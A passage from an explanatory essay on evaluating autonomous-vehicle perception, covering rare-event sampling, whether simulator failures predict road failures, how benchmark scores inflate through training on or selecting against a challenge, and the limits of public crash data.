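Variance here measures how much the estimate fluctuates from batch to batch. If one moment in 10,000 is critical, r is 4, and ordinary training would need at least 10,000 times as many examples to get an equally precise estimate.

The theorem requires that contributions from ordinary moments average out to zero and that each be about as large as a contribution from a critical moment. Liu and Feng argue that both conditions can hold approximately, the second mainly early in training, and that neither is strictly necessary for a large gain. The factor of 10,000 describes how efficiently the traffic learns, so it doesn't translate directly into 10,000 times fewer test drives.

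Someone also has to define "critical" in advance, which Liu and Feng call challenging. They use safety metrics to identify critical moments. A metric such as time to collision would again miss the truck loaded with traffic lights, so the method is better at finding dangerous manoeuvres than cases where the car dangerously misinterprets a scene. Converting the results into a rate also requires an accurate model of how people normally drive, and they warn that inaccurate simulations can make a car look safer or less safe than it is.

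### From the simulator to the road

In the closed-road trials by Liu and colleagues, the real vehicle failed to react in time to a pedestrian emerging from a hidden position in 73.3 per cent of runs. When a scooter accelerated towards it during a left turn, the vehicle failed to change course in 60 per cent of runs. These failures occurred even though the researchers had limited the vehicle's speed for safety. In the simulator, the average collision rate for left turns was 74.7 per cent.

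The similar percentages for left turns are not evidence that the simulator is accurate, because the simulated agents and the real vehicle ran different software, and the simulator counted collisions while the road test counted failures to change course. With 15 runs, a measured rate of 73.3 per cent is also compatible with a true rate between about 45 and 92 per cent. The road tests show that a real vehicle can fail in these layouts, but not that a particular car's failures in simulation predict its failures on the road. Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim, calling the tests definitive evidence that their scenes identify physical risks.

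That would take a study in which the same software drives the same scenes in both settings. Suppose a car drives 200 scenes and fails 40 in the simulator and 40 on the track. The failure rate is 20 per cent in both, but the simulator could be either useful or useless for finding faults:

| Scenes failed in both settings | Real failure rate after a simulated failure | Real failure rate after a simulated pass |
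|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | 6% |
| 8 | 20% | 20% |

In the second row, a simulated failure doesn't help predict which real scenes the car will fail. Although the overall failure rates are the same in simulation and in reality, engineers who fixed the 40 simulated failures would mostly be fixing problems that don't cause real failures.

Such a study must also stage scenes that the car passed in the simulator. Liu and colleagues understandably took only the most alarming scenes to a test track, but that can reveal only the simulator's false alarms, not the failures it misses, for instance because its virtual camera never gets dirty. Missed failures are more dangerous because nobody is looking for them.

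Liu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that training on simulated scenes helps an agent with real ones. After training an agent on their scenes, they tested it on 2,700 real images from 140 nuScenes segments, hand-picked for hidden risks such as a pedestrian standing at the roadside. The agent's planned path was 21.7 per cent closer to the recorded one than before the training. But this was an open-loop comparison with what one human driver did, and a path can be closer to the driver's on average and still hit the pedestrian.

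### How a challenge loses its value

The same experiment shows how much a score can improve once developers train on a challenge. Liu and colleagues trained the agent on scenes from eight routes in each of eight traffic situations and tested it on the two remaining routes. It collided in 3.1 per cent of the new scenes. Before such training, three agents had collided in an average of 82 per cent of scenes across all the routes.

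The agent may have become a much better driver. It may also have learned patterns specific to the generator, since the test scenes came from the same program and the same eight situations. For example, an agent could sensibly learn to slow down when a nearby vehicle blocks its view, but it could also learn to slow down when background traffic moves in the slightly unnatural way the generator produces, which is useless on a road. Testing the agent on another generator's scenes, on recorded dangerous situations and in ordinary traffic would help distinguish these explanations.

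If an image generator always draws smoke with the same soft edge, a detector trained on its images can learn to recognise the edge instead of the smoke. The National Academies discuss this kind of shortcut in machine learning generally. Engineers who anticipate a misleading pattern can design the training data so that the pattern no longer holds, and software that highlights which part of an image influenced the output can help them find patterns they didn't anticipate. The committee compares these tools to debuggers and notes that using them takes a lot of human labour.

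Even without training on a test, a developer can also get a misleadingly good score by using the test to choose between versions of its software. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a car's software, all of which would fail 10 per cent of cases in the long run. If it tests them all on the same 100 cases, the best version will typically fail only about five, by luck. The developer would then publish a failure rate half the true one. A challenge can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts, or by scoring the chosen version again on cases that the developer has never used.

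Challenges filtered against old models also lose value as those models go out of use and new ones fail on different cases.

### New cases from the road

Amos-Binks and colleagues want to keep adding new cases to a challenge by using errors made by deployed cars, which include oddities that no generator would have produced. But these errors become rarer as cars improve. A fleet that makes one usable error per million miles must drive 100 million miles to collect 100 cases, or a billion miles if its error rate falls tenfold.

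The supply is also biased towards errors that somebody notices. The National Academies note that the true paths of cars and pedestrians become available within seconds of a prediction, so a car can easily check its own forecasts automatically. An object that the car never detected and narrowly missed leaves no such record. Tesla has proposed "shadow mode", in which software compares what it would have done with what the human driver did and flags the differences. Liu and Feng observe that the literature gives no details of how this works.

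The companies hold the recordings a tester would need. The public mostly gets crash reports, which companies have had to file with NHTSA since 2021. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) calls this the only national archive for tracking the safety of self-driving vehicles, and says NHTSA uses it mainly to spot defects and enforce recalls. The archive doesn't include miles driven, so researchers cannot calculate crash rates from it or compare companies.

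According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so other companies' crash rates cannot be known. Waymo also lists the federal reports behind its statistics by report number, which lets outsiders repeat the calculation. Even so, the institute's researchers had to classify crashes from written descriptions, a method their study, *Rise of the machines*, calls "unsustainable" as fleets grow.

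Better crash statistics would help estimate how often failures happen but wouldn't supply new test cases. A written description can inspire a generated scene, but it doesn't contain the camera and lidar data, and a misperception that doesn't lead to a crash may never be written up. Regulators could require companies to give recordings of serious perception errors to an independent body, which would keep them secret and use them for testing. Companies would probably object that the recordings reveal how their systems work. Recordings from one company's sensors also can't be used directly to test a car whose cameras and lidar are mounted in different places, so the testing body would have to reconstruct each scene for every car, which could introduce errors.

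### Claims that a score can support

The easiest claim to support is that a failure exists. One case is enough, however unusual, if the failure is repeatable and people agree on the right answer. A generated case also needs some check that the generator didn't cause the failure. Engineers looking for faults to repair often need only such cases from a challenge.

Showing that one system beats another requires running both on the same cases and counting those that only one of them fails. Suppose system A fails 60 of 500 cases and system B fails 45. If they share 40 failures, A alone fails 20 cases and B alone fails five. Equally good systems would produce a split that uneven less than 1 per cent of the time. If they share only ten failures, the split is 50 to 35, which could easily be chance. Even a clear win holds only for the cases tested and the weights the organisers gave to severity. If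 A does better in smoke and B in floods, the winner depends on how many cases of each the organisers included, and the ranking could change on roads where smoke and floods occur in different proportions.

To estimate a failure rate on the road, the tester needs a measured frequency for every kind of scene, test cases typical of each kind, and evidence that failures in the test match failures in traffic. Even then, adding up the failures from each kind covers only the scenes on the list. If smoke adds 2 failures per 100,000 drives and floods add 3, the car fails at least 5 times per 100,000 drives, and unlisted scenes can only raise the number. A perception challenge can therefore give a lower bound on the failure rate. An upper bound has to come from miles driven on real roads, where unlisted scenes occur at their natural frequency, and the 3/n bound determines how many miles that takes.
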